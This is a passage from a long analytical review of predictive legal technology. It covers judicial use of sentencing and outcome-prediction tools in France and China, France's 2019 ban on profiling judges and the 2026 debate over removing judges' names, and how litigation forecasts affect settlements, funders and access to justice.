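Only one of the studies here gave judges a tool built from past rulings and observed how they used it. Hyde, Delaborde and colleagues (2025), in *Droit et intelligence artificielle*, report on a test in the family division of a court in a large French city. About six judges had access to the commercial product JurisData Analytics for three months and then two more. It searched roughly 10,000 decisions and produced statistics on the sums that courts award after a divorce to the spouse whose standard of living will fall.

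The judges had agreed to use the tool as much as they could, but each had to deliver 80 to 100 decisions a month. Two never used it. One of them said she could not spare more than ten minutes on a case. Another judge gave two difficult cases to a trainee to explore, and the most active users tried the tool on about ten cases.

Some judges decided first, then consulted the tool to see whether their figure was within the usual range. One judge who did this in three cases found support for her decision in two and nothing comparable in the third. Deciding first leaves less room for anchoring, although a judge may still revise a figure that looks unusual. More often, judges used the tool for complicated cases in which experience gave them little guidance. A judge without a figure in mind is probably easier to influence, and the database has few good matches for an unusual case.

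The trial was too small to measure any effect on awards, but it shows that a tool can fail to influence judges because they have no time to open it. The court's managers had little influence either. They monitored how many cases each judge closed and how old the open ones were, but the judges said nobody could tell them what sum to award.

### Sentencing tools and deviation alerts in China

Chinese courts have gone further, partly in response to large differences in sentences between judges and regions, which the legal scholar Shi calls a "chronic and stubborn disease". They have introduced three kinds of tool: searches for similar cases, suggested sentences, and alerts when a ruling departs from the usual pattern.

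The alerts have been an official idea since at least 2017, when the English edition of *中国法院信息化发展报告*, a report on information technology in the Chinese courts, recommended warning judges whose rulings deviate, so that courts across the country decide similar cases alike. In 2018 the Supreme People's Court introduced a system that lists similar cases, and the court's president urged all judges to consult them, according to the China Justice Observer. By January 2019 some courts had tried to develop an "abnormal judgment warning", The Diplomat (2019) reported, which went automatically to the judge's superiors, who could then start a review. Courts used it mainly for criminal sentences.

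The best-documented sentencing tool is Shanghai's "206" system. It suggests a sentence after comparing the case with past verdicts across more than 50 variables, including the suspect's employment and whether the victim has forgiven the suspect. *When Algorithms Meet Justice* (Wu and Lin, 2026) studied the system using data from the city's prosecutors. Judges accepted 75.8% of prosecutors' sentencing recommendations made with AI support and 65.6% of those made without it. Cases with AI support also took 23% less time.

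The higher acceptance rate has several possible explanations. The system may have helped prosecutors anticipate what judges wanted, judges may have trusted its figures more, or prosecutors may have used it in simpler cases. Wu and Lin did observe anchoring in their fieldwork, but among prosecutors, who found it very hard to depart from a sentence once they had seen it on the screen. Defence lawyers had no access to the system and often did not know that prosecutors were using it.

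The most detailed recent account of judges is Luo's *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity* (2026), which draws on fieldwork and court documents. Luo reports that judges must search for similar cases before they rule, and that internal court authorities often define what counts as similar. Some platforms flag a draft that diverges from earlier rulings and propose a correction. A judge who wants to keep the draft must first justify it to the court's leadership. One provincial high court described the change as a move from "person-watching-person to algorithm-watching-person".

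In Kentucky a judge could depart from a recommendation by saying two words on the telephone, but under the procedure Luo describes, the judge has to persuade a superior. That should discourage departures much more, although Luo gives no figures on how often alerts appear or lead judges to change a draft. The Jamestown Foundation describes resistance to this kind of oversight at a court in Yibin, in Sichuan province, which built a supervision platform after many judges had objected that they wanted to try cases independently.

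Courts were still using similar-case searches, sentencing suggestions and alerts in early 2026, according to Luo and to Wu and Lin. It is less clear how widely they use the alerts. The journalist Stephen Chen quotes a Supreme People's Court official as saying that the "smart court" system connects to every working judge's desk, but the software may not check every sentence. Official guidance treats AI as an aid that leaves the decision to the judge, as the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice notes. But judges may find that formal freedom hard to use in a court that requires them to defend departures to their superiors.

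### Does a prediction give a judge a reason?

Even if judges could ignore predictions without penalty, it is not obvious why they should want to see them. Bex and Prakken (2021) argue in *On the relevance of algorithmic decision predictors for judicial decision making* that a prediction gives a judge no useful information about an individual case if the system cannot justify the predicted ruling in legal terms.

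If 80% of a model's "dismiss" outputs were correct in testing, that figure describes a set of past cases. It applies to future cases only if judges continue to decide on the same grounds, the mix of cases stays the same, and the model was right for reasons that will last. Even then, it describes a group, and to apply it to one case, a judge must assume that nothing else known about the case matters.

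Bex and Prakken illustrate this in a follow-up paper, *Can Predictive Justice Improve the Predictability and Consistency of Judicial Decision-Making?* Suppose that 80% of people with an Italian first name are Italian. If you know only that a man is called Giovanni, 80% is a sensible estimate of the chance that he is Italian. If you then learn that his surname is Dutch, that estimate is no longer sensible.

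A model's overall accuracy may not apply to the case in front of the judge. For example, a model might predict "dismiss" in 1,000 cases, of which 700 are clear and 300 are hard. If it is right in 665 of the clear cases (95%) and 135 of the hard ones (45%), it is right in 80% overall. A judge who can see that a case is hard should not rely on the 80%. But the judge has to study the facts and the law to find out whether the case is hard, and after that the prediction adds little. For the same reason, Bex and Prakken reject the idea that the prediction is the "normal" ruling, from which a judge should depart only in special circumstances.

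Doctors consult software that detects skin cancer better than they do, but Bex and Prakken argue that this doesn't show judges should accept similar help. The doctor and the software perform the same task, and a laboratory can check both answers. A judge decides a case, while the model only predicts the decision, right or wrong. If every judge followed the model, its accuracy would rise to 100% whether or not the rulings were right.

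They accept that software could help by giving legal reasons, but they say the judge should then assess those reasons and disregard the fact that a model predicted the outcome. When they wrote this in 2021, text-based predictors could not give such reasons. Language models now can, but an orderly legal argument can still support the wrong outcome, as GPT-5.4's did in *Tergek*. French appeal law treats unofficial compensation tables in a similar way. Hyde and colleagues note that the Cour de cassation overturns awards based on such a table instead of the circumstances of the case.

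### The case for warning judges about unusual rulings

The best reply to Bex and Prakken is that judges' own reasons do not explain all of their rulings. One of the French family judges said that, depending on his mood, he might award €28,000 in a divorce case on a Monday and €15,000 in the same case on a Tuesday. Hyde and colleagues regard this as hypothetical, but differences between judges are well documented. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite studies that found extreme variation between judges in asylum cases, even though courts had assigned the cases at random. Two applicants with equally strong claims can therefore receive different decisions because different judges heard them. This is unjust to one of them, and neither can discover it from the written reasons.

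On this view, a warning that a ruling is unusual can prompt the judge to look for a legal reason for it, even if the warning is not itself a legal reason. If the judge finds a good one, the ruling stands. Otherwise, the judge reconsiders. Judges already ask colleagues what they would do, and a database can represent many more of them.

Some evidence suggests that the average of many judges' decisions can be better than an individual judge's. In a study of bail decisions reviewed by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, Kleinberg and colleagues trained one model to predict what judges would decide instead of what defendants would do. In simulations, that model's decisions led to less crime than the judges' own, probably because it left out some of their inconsistency. But bail decisions have a measurable aim, whereas observing what a couple do after a divorce can't show whether the award was right.

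Bex and Prakken see no objection in principle to judges relying on predictions if a legal system chose to minimise wrong decisions over the long run and research showed that predictions achieved this. But they think most legal procedures aim at justice in the individual case. A bank can accept unfair refusals as long as its loans make money overall, but a court owes each person a decision based on their own circumstances.

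The contrast between consistency and individual justice is less sharp than it looks, because a litigant who loses through a judge's inconsistency has not received individual justice either. The harder problem is that a warning about departing from the prediction cannot show whether the judge is inconsistent or the case is unusual. Suppose a model treats two thefts as identical and predicts 12 months for both. One thief was buying medicine for a child and deserves 6 months. The other robbed a patient in his care and deserves 18. Two judges see the difference, but each sets a sentence 2 months away from the deserved one, and a warning then moves each sentence halfway towards 12.

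| | Deserved | Judge A, before and after | Judge B, before and after | Average error, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First thief | 6 | 4 → 8 | 8 → 10 | 2 → 3 |
| Second thief | 18 | 16 → 14 | 20 → 16 | 2 → 3 |

The gap between the judges' sentences halves, from 4 months to 2, but the sentences get worse. If both thieves had deserved 12 months and the judges had chosen 10 and 14, the same warning would have moved them to 11 and 13 and halved the error. Whether a warning helps therefore depends on how much of the variation in sentences comes from the judges and how much comes from details of the case that the model misses.

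A warning that states a rule is more useful than one that gives only a number. The French judges learned at a meeting that a nearby appeal court usually awarded nothing after marriages of less than ten years. After discussing this, they favoured a threshold of five years. If software showed judges such a pattern, they could accept or dispute it on legal grounds.

### Evidence that could settle the dispute

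Supporters and critics of showing judges predictions both expect rulings to vary less between judges, so a fall in variation would not settle their disagreement. Researchers also need to know whether the rulings improve. They could give the same written cases to many judges and randomly assign each judge to see no prediction, a prediction alone, a prediction with legal reasons, or a prediction with a warning that a superior will review any departure from it. The researchers would deliberately make some predictions wrong. Experienced judges would then rate the quality of each ruling without knowing which group it came from.

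The case for warnings would be strong if judges corrected their own mistakes but rejected the false predictions. If they followed false predictions as readily as sound ones, Bex and Prakken's worry about "intellectual laziness" would be justified. The Chinese systems combine a number with the threat of review, and comparing the groups would also show which of the two caused any harm.

Written cases don't reproduce the workload that kept the French judges from using their tool, so researchers would also need to run a later trial in real courts. They could not plant false predictions in real cases, but they could randomise which judges receive warnings and compare how often appeal courts overturn those judges' rulings, provided the appeal judges do not use the same software. Wu and Lin suggest requiring judges to form an initial opinion before they consult an AI system. If judges also recorded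 that opinion, researchers could see which rulings changed after the judge saw the prediction, and in whose favour.

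## Should people be allowed to profile individual judges?

Judge profiling means using a judge's identity to analyse, compare or predict that judge's rulings. Court managers can use it to control judges, and newspapers, law firms and angry litigants can use it from outside the courts. France made it a crime in 2019. In 2026 the French parliament debated going further by removing judges' names from published rulings, but decided against it. In the United States, companies openly sell profiles of judges.

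### SupraLegem and the judges' unions

The French dispute began with SupraLegem, a website that two developers built in 2016. *Rapport Cadiet to Article 33*, written by one of them under the name pommedeterresautee, describes it as a side project for tax work. The software labelled each decision with details such as the court, the panel, the topic and the winner. A tax lawyer could then find and read the rulings with a particular outcome.

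Anyone could also count the same labels for each judge. French administrative courts hear migrants' appeals against orders to leave the country, and each appeal has a clear winner. In 2016 the legal website Village de la Justice published an article that used SupraLegem to compare how often individual presiding judges rejected these appeals. Its title suggested that AI had cast doubt on some judges' impartiality. pommedeterresautee maintains that the developers "weren't trying to 'score' judges", but their tool made it easy to do so.

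A law of October 2016 had just provided for free online publication of all court decisions, and the law professor Loïc Cadiet led an official mission on how to do it. The mission's report, Ministère de la Justice's *L'open data des décisions de justice* (2017), followed hearings with judges' unions, legal publishers and researchers. By the developer's account, three of the four unions cited SupraLegem as a warning. The SJA, which represents administrative judges, complained that the site had ranked judges on their immigration decisions. It feared lawyers would try to have judges with an unfavourable label removed from their cases. The Union syndicale des magistrats (USM), which represents judges and prosecutors in the ordinary courts, thought comparisons between judges could affect their careers. It also warned of forum shopping, which means choosing where to bring a case to get a favourable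 judge.

The fourth union, the Syndicat de la magistrature, wanted stronger anonymisation in sensitive cases but opposed removing judges' names because it believed judges should not hide. The developer has an interest in how people remember these hearings, but the account repeats the unions' criticisms at length.

It also says that judges' names did not improve SupraLegem's model. This is plausible for tax law but less likely to hold where judges openly differ, for example over whether a small child should live alternately with each parent.

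### What the 2019 law bans

Article 33 of France's justice reform law of 23 March 2019 leaves judges' names in published decisions but bans anyone from reusing the identity data of judges, prosecutors or court clerks with the purpose or effect of evaluating, analysing, comparing or predicting their professional practices, "real or supposed". Offenders risk up to five years in prison and a fine of €300,000, or €1.5 million for a company. The data-protection authority can also impose penalties. Because the law covers effects as well as purposes, a company can be liable even if it compiled its figures on judges for another reason.

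Article 33 applies only when someone reuses the identity data of court personnel. It doesn't affect most legal analytics or most work on predicting court decisions, although people often describe it as a ban on one or the other.

| Activity | Does the ban cover it? |
|---|---|
| Predicting from the facts whether a dismissal claim will succeed | No |
| Comparing the average damages that two courts award | No |
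| Counting how often a named lawyer wins | No |
| Publishing the share of appeals that each named judge rejects | Yes |
| Giving a model the judge's name to improve its forecast | Yes |
| Studying whether particular judges sentence men and women differently | Yes, on its wording, which has no exception for research |
| Publishing figures for a court that has only one family judge | Unclear |

The last case is unclear because the figures contain no identity data, yet every local lawyer would know whom they describe.

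The Constitutional Council, which reviews French laws before they take effect, upheld France's ban on profiling judges in decision 2019-778 DC of 21 March 2019. It accepted that parliament wanted to prevent profiling that could lead litigants to choose their court strategically or could distort the working of justice. It also held that the ban did not upset the balance between the parties to a case. That is harder to accept when one side's lawyers appear before the same judge every week, because they can learn the judge's tendencies from experience while the other side is barred from learning them from data.

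### The campaign to remove the names

The ban did not satisfy USM. In a note of May 2025, USM (2025) said it had opposed the plan for open decisions since 2018 as incompatible with judges' independence and dangerous for everyone named. A month later, in a joint letter with a court staff union, USM (2025) told the justice minister, Gérald Darmanin, that threats were multiplying. Judges could already ask to have their names hidden for safety or privacy reasons, but the unions called the procedure complex and restrictive. They also pointed out that a new law on drug trafficking allowed prison officers to appear under a staff number alone. USM speaks for a large part of the profession, and its *Note de l’Union syndicale des magistrats relative au projet de loi* (2026) puts the union's share of the vote in that year's professional elections at 61%.

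In July 2025 a working group led by Daniel Ludet, an honorary judge of the Cour de cassation, took the same side. Its report, *Rapport sur l’évolution de l’open data des décisions de justice* (Ministère de la Justice, 2025), recommends removing the names of judges, clerks and lawyers from all decisions before online publication. The national lawyers' council did not want judges' names hidden, but insisted that if they were, lawyers' names should be hidden too.

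The report distinguishes the trial, where everyone in the courtroom can learn who the judge is, from the later publication of the judgment. About 1.3 million decisions were already online, and the courts expected to eventually add around two million a year. They planned to start publishing criminal judgments from trial and appeal courts by the end of 2026. A program can use the names in two million judgments to compile a judge's record, which a reader can't do from a single judgment.

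Under the group's plan, legal publishers, technology companies and researchers could obtain fuller versions of the decisions under a licence, generally for a fee. The Ludet report's draft law kept the ban on profiling and the penalties for breaking it, so licence holders could not have ranked judges either. The group was almost unanimous about removing names, but most of its 12 members were judges, prosecutors or court officials. None was a practising lawyer or a journalist, although the group heard from more than 60 people outside it.

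### How parliament rejected the plan

The government took up the idea in Article 10 of a criminal-justice bill, which it sent to the Senate on 18 March 2026. The Sénat's *Projet de loi sur la justice criminelle et le respect des victimes* gives the aim as the "anonymisation" of justice professionals. According to an amendment in the Assemblée nationale, Article 10 covered both online decisions and the copies of rulings that courts give to third parties. So a journalist who asked a court for a judgment would have received it without the judge's name. The Senate approved the plan in April after removing lawyers from its scope.

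The National Assembly's law committee deleted Article 10 on 10 June. The article came back before the full Assembly, where members of four party groups, from the radical left to the far right, proposed deleting it again. The Assembly deleted it on 2 July.

Supporters of deletion had different reasons. In *Amendement n° 6*, a Socialist proposal, Houlié (2026) argued that rulings would be harder to understand and analyse without the names. In the debate, he gave the example of Gwenola Joly-Coz, a former president of the appeal court in Poitiers, who had brought the concept of coercive control into domestic-violence cases, after which other courts adopted it. Names help people trace such developments, but Houlié's argument is in some tension with the 2019 ban, which already forbids using a judge's identity to "analyse" that judge's practices. A legal historian who tracked the concept through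 one judge's decisions might violate the ban.

K/Bidi, Castor and colleagues (2026), in *Amendement n° 26*, objected that wealthy companies could rebuild the missing information while citizens and independent researchers could not. Gabrielle Cathala of La France insoumise cited the 1789 Declaration of the Rights of Man, which lets society hold public officials to account, and noted that the Syndicat de la magistrature also wanted the article removed. The union had held that position since the Cadiet hearings. Sylvie Josserand of the far-right Rassemblement national argued that judges rule in the name of the people, and that the people should know who those judges are.

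According to the Assemblée nationale's *Séance du jeudi 2 juillet 2026* (2026), Darmanin replied that the council that oversees the judiciary, USM and the heads of the Cour de cassation all supported the plan. He warned of hostile magazines publishing statistics on which judges release more foreigners. He also said some consultancies advise clients to commit an offence in a district where the courts are lenient.

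On 8 July a joint committee of both houses dropped Article 10. *Rapport fait au nom de la commission mixte paritaire* (Bergantz, Margueritte and Vérien, 2026) records that negotiators from both houses still favoured the measure but gave it up to save the rest of the bill. The final text, *Projet de loi sur la justice criminelle et le respect des victimes* (Sénat, 2026), has no provision on judges' names, and its own Article 10 concerns pre-trial detention. It became Law no. 2026-651 on 23 July 2026 (Ministère de la Justice, *Entrée en vigueur des dispositions pénales de la loi n° 2026-651*, 2026). The 2019 rules therefore still apply. Courts publish judges' names unless there is a specific risk, and profiling judges remains a crime.

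### Has anyone enforced the ban?

No conviction for judge profiling appears to have become public in the seven years since the ban. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 73* (2026) shows that nobody cited a prosecution when the law committee debated Article 10, although either side could have used one to argue that the ban worked or that people were breaking it.

The lack of cases could mean that companies obey the law, since a business that sells rankings of judges would be easy to catch. It could equally mean that offenders keep their profiles to themselves. Sébastien Huyghe, a member of the committee who wanted the names removed, argued that the ban cannot stop people from profiling judges privately in their offices. A law firm can keep a spreadsheet that no outsider sees, and a company abroad can download French decisions with little fear of prosecution in France. Language models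 have also made profiling easier, because users no longer need to write software to sort hundreds of rulings by judge and outcome.

The ban therefore probably works best against public rankings and worst against private ones.

### The American market for judge profiles

American lawyers can buy the kind of statistics on named judges that French lawyers are not allowed to compile. Lex Machina, owned by the legal publisher LexisNexis, and Thomson Reuters' Westlaw sell figures such as how often a judge grants requests to dismiss a case and how long the judge takes to rule. Lawyers can use these to decide whether a request is worth the client's money. Researchers at Syracuse University publish each US immigration judge's asylum denial rate for free. Publishing these rates is very close to the use of SupraLegem that alarmed French judges.

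A French-style ban would probably conflict with the US Constitution's protection of free speech, which covers the publication of facts from public court records. A 2022 US law instead protects federal judges by letting them have their home addresses and similar details removed from the internet, while leaving their professional records open. Congress passed it after a lawyer with a grudge went to a federal judge's home in 2020 and killed her son.

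### Would hiding names protect judges?

Judges and prosecutors do face real threats. In the July debate, Cathala said that far-right activists had sent death threats to the presiding judge and prosecutors in the trial of the politician Marine Le Pen, and that they had spent a long time under police protection. But that trial was among the most closely reported in France, so removing names from the copies in a database would not have hidden their identities. Cathala also mentioned that judges' home addresses were being circulated, which Article 10 did not address.

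Hiding names would not do much to protect judges from the people involved in ordinary cases either. A father who loses custody has usually seen the judge in court. Anne Bergantz, who defended Article 10 as the Assembly's rapporteur, stressed that parties would still know who had judged them. Removing names mainly protects judges from strangers who want to compile a judge's rulings from many cases, as in the magazine rankings that Darmanin described. The 2019 ban already makes those rankings a crime, so the added benefit is in stopping people the ban cannot reach, such as private profilers and people who run foreign websites.

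Rankings can do harm even if every number in them is correct. Suppose that 100 judges treat immigration appeals in exactly the same way and each reject 80% of them in the long run. Each judge decides 40 appeals. If *X* is the number that a judge rejects, the binomial distribution gives

P(*X* ≥ 37) ≈ 0.03 and P(*X* ≤ 27) ≈ 0.04

By chance alone, about three of the judges will reject more than 92% of their appeals and about four will reject fewer than 68%. A magazine could name the "harshest" and "softest" judges in the country even though they all have identical habits. Real comparisons are harder still because judges hear different kinds of case. Many French rulings also come from panels of three whose votes stay secret, so a presiding judge may be blamed for a decision that the other two made.

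### Does profiling lead to forum shopping?

Forum shopping only works if a litigant can choose the court and predict who will hear the case there. A French claimant can sometimes choose, for example, between the court where the defendant lives and the one where the harm occurred. But each court's president decides which judges sit in which division. A profile of one judge is therefore of limited use in a large court, though it is more useful in a small one where the same judge hears every case of a given kind.

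Neither the ban nor Article 10 would stop people from choosing between courts based on past rulings. Darmanin's consultancies need to know which district is lenient, and they can calculate that without judges' names.

In the best-known American example of judge shopping, almost a quarter of new US patent lawsuits in 2021 went to a single federal judge in Waco, Texas. Patent owners did not need sophisticated software to choose him, because he had publicly encouraged them to sue there and the court's rules all but guaranteed that he would hear their cases. In 2022 the district's chief judge ordered that new patent cases filed in Waco be distributed at random among a dozen judges. Random assignment deals with the problem directly, because litigants who know the judges' habits still cannot choose their judge. Random assignment would be much harder in a small French court with only one family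 judge.

### Who gains if profiling is legal?

Lawyers have long profiled judges from memory. In the committee debate, Émeline K/Bidi said that some family judges firmly oppose alternating residence for young children, while others favour it. A local lawyer who knows this can advise a parent to settle before the hearing. A parent without a lawyer, or with one from another city, lacks this knowledge. Large firms also have their own case files, which contain judges' names whatever the courts publish. Removing names from public copies would therefore leave local lawyers and large firms with information that other people could no longer get.

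Allowing people to profile judges does not automatically give everyone equal access to the results. American judge analytics are commercial products for lawyers, and a person who cannot afford a lawyer is unlikely to buy a subscription. Free public statistics, like those from Syracuse, would do more for equal access, but campaigners could also use them more easily against judges.

The case for profiling judges is stronger when it is done for research. To find out whether the outcome of an appeal depends on who hears it, researchers need to know which rulings came from the same judge, but not the judge's name. The Cour de cassation could replace each name with a random code and give the data to approved researchers, who would publish how much judges differ but no individual scores. Hearing dates and other details could still identify a judge, so the data would need the same controlled access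 as other sensitive case texts.

French law offers researchers no clear way to compare judges, even if they replace names with codes. The ban covers any reuse of identity data to compare judges, and a code derived from a name arguably still counts. The licences proposed in the Ludet report would have let a researcher obtain the full decisions, but using them to compare judges would still have been an offence. An exception for approved research would let the public learn how much a ruling depends on the judge, while publishing a list of "soft" judges would remain a crime.

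## How does prediction affect litigants and the development of the law?

Most civil disputes end in a settlement, so a forecast can change how much money people receive even if no judge ever sees it. Lawyers and investors who rely on forecasts may also turn away some claims, and courts can develop the law only through the cases that reach them.

### How a forecast changes a settlement

Suppose a customer sues a company for 100,000. A trial would cost each side 15,000 in legal fees, which neither can recover. If *p* is the customer's estimate of her chance of winning and *q* is the company's estimate of the same chance, then

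the least she will accept = 100,000 × *p* − 15,000

the most the company will pay = 100,000 × *q* + 15,000

A woman suing a company can settle only if the company will pay at least what she will accept. In this invented example, her real chance of winning is 50%, and anyone with a forecast knows it.

| Who has a forecast | Customer's estimate | Company's estimate | Settlement range |
|---|---|---|---|
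| Neither | 70% | 30% | None: she wants 55,000 and the company will pay 45,000 |
| Both | 50% | 50% | 35,000–65,000 |
| Customer only | 50% | 30% | 35,000–45,000 |
| Company only, customer too optimistic | 70% | 50% | 55,000–65,000 |
| Company only, customer too pessimistic | 30% | 50% | 15,000–65,000 |

Without the forecast, the two confident sides go to trial and spend 30,000 between them. If both have the forecast and settle at 50,000, each ends up 15,000 better off than it would on average at trial.

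When only the company has a forecast, the settlement depends on how the customer misjudges her case. If she is too optimistic, she holds out for at least 55,000, and the company pays because a trial would cost it 65,000 on average. If she is too pessimistic, she will accept anything above 15,000. A company that has dealt with many such customers can guess that she is pessimistic and offer 20,000. She takes it, although a trial would have left her with 35,000 on average.

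Now suppose her claim is unusual but sound. Its real chance of success is 80%, but the model was trained on few cases like it and outputs 20%. If both sides believe the model, they will settle for between 5,000 and 35,000, although a trial would have left her with 65,000 on average. Neither side will discover the error, because a settlement produces no ruling to compare with the forecast.

She may not even find a lawyer. Many American lawyers work for a share of the winnings and bear the costs themselves. If the share is one third and the chance of winning is 20%, the lawyer can expect a fee of about 6,700 (100,000 × 1/3 × 0.2) for 15,000 worth of work. The lawyer breaks even at a 45% chance, and so will also turn away a client whose chance really is 40%.

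### A forecasting tool built for a bank

Researchers in Romania have built a one-sided tool of this kind. In *Improving Legal Judgement Prediction in Romanian with Long Text Encoders*, Masala, Rebedea and Velicu (2024) trained models to predict whether a bank or the customer suing it would win. One of the three researchers works for the bank BRD, whose legal department supplied the customers' pleas as the court had received them. The researchers aimed to help legal teams assign resources by "filtering out *unwinnable* cases".

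The pleas were written before the rulings, so the models were forecasting the outcomes. There were only 326 pleas, 236 about administration fees and 90 about the enforcement of debts, so the researchers first trained the models on judges' summaries of about 29,000 older banking cases. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen win above a randomly chosen loss. Guessing scores 50%. The best models scored 73% on the fee disputes and 70% on the enforcement disputes, compared with about 79% on the judges' summaries. The scores on the pleas are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers chose the length of training that gave the best results on the test cases. Each test on the enforcement disputes used only 18 cases.

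A bank with hundreds of similar disputes can still benefit financially from a weak forecast, because the errors average out across cases. A customer with one dispute can't average out errors and has no archive to learn from, while the bank has an archive of pleas by people who sued it.

Some customers could benefit, because a bank that expects to lose has a reason to pay early. But the model uses only the customer's side of the argument. If a poorly written plea lowers a sound claim's predicted chance of success, the bank will fight the people least able to continue the case. Masala and colleagues report testing the tool, but not using it in live disputes, and they state openly in their ethics statement that it is meant "to help one of the sides in a trial".

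### Who uses forecasts to choose cases?

By 2024, litigation funders were already using software to find cases. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Helps Litigation Funders Mine Court Dockets for Legal Gold* (2024), the American funder Legalist used an algorithm to search court records by features such as the court, the judge and the type of case. The British funder Apex used its model mainly to identify cases it did not want. Both had people assess a case before committing money. This review protects the investor from a bad case that the software rates highly, but at Legalist nobody would look at a good case that the software had missed.

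More recent tools use language models. Bloomberg Government's *AI Is Disrupting Mass Torts With the Promise of Lower Costs* (2026) describes Theo AI, a start-up whose product builds on Google's Gemini and other models. The start-up sells forecasts to the legal departments of large American companies, and Mustang Litigation Funding uses the product to review and select cases. Theo AI's co-founder says the product is 95.6% accurate, but that figure means little without a baseline.

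Insurers have long estimated what lawsuits will cost them. An industry white paper, *How Big Data Artificial Intelligence and Litigation Funding*, describes models based on more than 14,000 cases and settlements, which insurers use to set prices and reserves. Their opponents now make forecasts too. Rabb (2026), in *The Big Data/AI 'Revolution' Is Driving Up Verdicts, Settlements*, reports that some American claimants' firms test their arguments on as many as 1,200 online mock jurors. In one case, a victim of child sexual abuse had a settlement offer of $15 million. The mock juries suggested that even a poor result at trial would bring at least $77 million, and the real jury awarded $485 million. The example comes from a book by lawyers who promote the method, so it is hardly typical, but it illustrates how claimants can use a forecast to avoid accepting too little.

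It is not clear whether prediction leads to more lawsuits or fewer. Axios's *AI tells lawyers how judges are likely to rule* (2023) forecast that predictions would reduce the number of cases, especially those brought by lawyers who earn nothing if they lose. PYMNTS's *AI Is Making Litigation Profitable at Smaller Claim Sizes* (2026) reports that AI makes smaller claims worth bringing but also helps firms concentrate on cases likely to produce a large award. A person with a small, uncertain claim could therefore be better or worse off.

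Defendants can also change their behaviour to influence the forecast. *Deep Learning Meets Deep Pockets*, by the American law firm Winston & Strawn, suggests that companies fight harder in the early stages of a case so that funders' software does not mark them as easy targets. This would raise costs for every claimant, including those who never sought a funder.

The sound claims that prediction systems reject are hard to count. The funder Burford has tested AI on its own closed cases, but these tests cannot show how the cases it declined would have ended. A funder could learn whether its low scores are right by backing a small random sample of low-scored cases, though it would lose money on most of them.

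### Forecasts for people without lawyers

Five or six rural counties in the US state of Georgia have no resident lawyers. According to Alexander, in *Litigation Outcome Prediction, Access to Justice, and Legal Endogeneity*, people there on low incomes may get a couple of hours a month with a visiting legal-aid lawyer at the public library, and otherwise they go without. If they don't have even an imperfect forecast of how a court would decide their case, they have to guess.

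A free forecast would most help the pessimistic customer in the settlement example. If she knew she had a 50% chance of winning, she would refuse the 20,000 and hold out for at least 35,000. A forecast would also help someone with a 5% chance. A trial would cost them 15,000 and win them an average of 5,000, so an accurate warning would save them 10,000 on average.

Fewer hopeless suits would help other people too. The law professor Samir Parikh told Bloomberg Government that in mass torts, where thousands of people sue over the same harm, every dollar paid on a weak claim is taken from someone with a sound one. Even critics such as Valvoda, Thompson and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Ethics of Automating Legal Actors* that refusing to use language technology in law could be a moral failure, like withholding a new medical treatment. They point out that people avoid lawyers partly because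 the cost of a case is unclear at the start.

Better forecasts could also widen the range of cases that lawyers take. Alexander suggests that a lawyer could balance a few risky cases with many safe ones, or discover claims that others overlook. Gregg Shavitz, a Florida injury lawyer, learned by accident that his clients had unpaid wages, and built one of the busiest practices in the country on such claims. Software might help lawyers find other neglected types of claim without relying on chance.

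The main obstacle is that the people who need forecasts most are the least profitable customers. Tenants facing eviction have little money, and the records of their cases are scattered across local courts. Alexander found only a few tools built for such people, and these followed fixed rules rather than predicting outcomes. Alexander proposes that large law firms pay for better tools from their pro bono budgets.

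General-purpose language models have since made it much cheaper to ask for a forecast. British legal advice organisations already use such models, according to Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), though not necessarily for predictions. The accuracy problems described earlier remain, including some models' tendency to overestimate claimants' chances. In Stanford HAI's *Harnessing AI to Improve Access to Justice in Civil Courts*, the law professor David Freeman Engstrom warns that errors and bias most harm people with low incomes. He prefers tools that avoid complex legal reasoning, and wants courts to take charge of them instead of leaving them to the market. Such tools could help someone fill in a form, but could not help them judge whether an offer of 20,000 is fair.

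Arbel (2025) fears that if cheap legal help from AI lets many more people sue, the legal system will respond by narrowing their rights and tightening its procedures. People would then get into court more easily but win less there. Arbel proposes that courts use AI themselves to handle more cases.

### Claims that no longer reach a court

In 2005 the Supreme Court of California decided *Elisa B. v. Superior Court*. Emily B. wanted child support from her former partner, Elisa B., for twins Emily had conceived by artificial insemination while they were a couple. The law referred to a "mother" and a "father", and no California court had decided such a case. The judges reasoned from earlier cases about other unusual families, including one in which a woman had raised her half-brother as her son, and ruled that Elisa had to pay.

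Alexander doubts that a prediction tool would have given Emily much chance. He compares such a tool to a judge in an old joke told by Oliver Wendell Holmes. One farmer sues another for breaking his churn, and the judge rules for the defendant because he finds nothing about churns in the statutes. Alexander was writing about tools that could not reason by analogy. Current language models are much better at it, and one might well find the argument that won Emily's case. But it would still have to guess whether judges would accept an argument that no court in the state had accepted before.

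If lawyers decline every claim like Emily's, the pattern in the data can never change. Suppose a new kind of claim has a 10% chance of winning each time someone brings it, and a single win would change the law for everyone in the same position. If 50 people a year sue, the chance of at least one win is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or 99.5%. If lawyers turn most of them away and only two go ahead, it is 1 − 0.9², or 19%. The calculation treats the cases as independent, which exaggerates the first figure because judges tend to follow each other, but the gap would remain large.

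New data may then make the low score seem even more justified, for example if the two people who go ahead lose because they have no lawyer. Alexander calls the general danger "super stare decisis". Stare decisis is the principle that courts follow their earlier decisions, and here lawyers would apply it before any judge had seen the case.

Several of Alexander's remedies depend on people. Law firms should never reject a client on a score alone, and public agencies should bring the types of case that private lawyers neglect. A more technical proposal is to give extra weight in training to unusual claims that succeeded. The model would then rate a future claimant like Emily B. more favorably, but it would also overestimate the chances of most unusual claims, so a client who pays for accurate forecasts may not want it.

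### Judges as makers of law

Valvoda and colleagues explain why losing unusual cases matters so much in common-law countries such as England and the United States. When a judge there decides a new question, later judges must follow the ruling in similar cases. Judges therefore make law as well as apply it, and they sometimes have to respond to changes in society or morals. A model trained on past rulings reflects the law as it was. Valvoda and colleagues use *Roe v. Wade* as an example of a decision that combined legal, moral and political questions, and the case also shows how quickly such a model can go out of date. American judges had to accept a constitutional right to abortion for almost 50 years, until the Supreme Court overruled *Roe* in 2022.

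They are mainly concerned with automating the work of judges and lawyers, which goes well beyond prediction, but two of their warnings also apply to it. One is about centralised power. Legal expertise is spread among thousands of people who work separately and can check each other. England alone has more than 3,000 judicial posts. If all these people depended on a few systems, the suppliers would gain influence over the law without holding public office.

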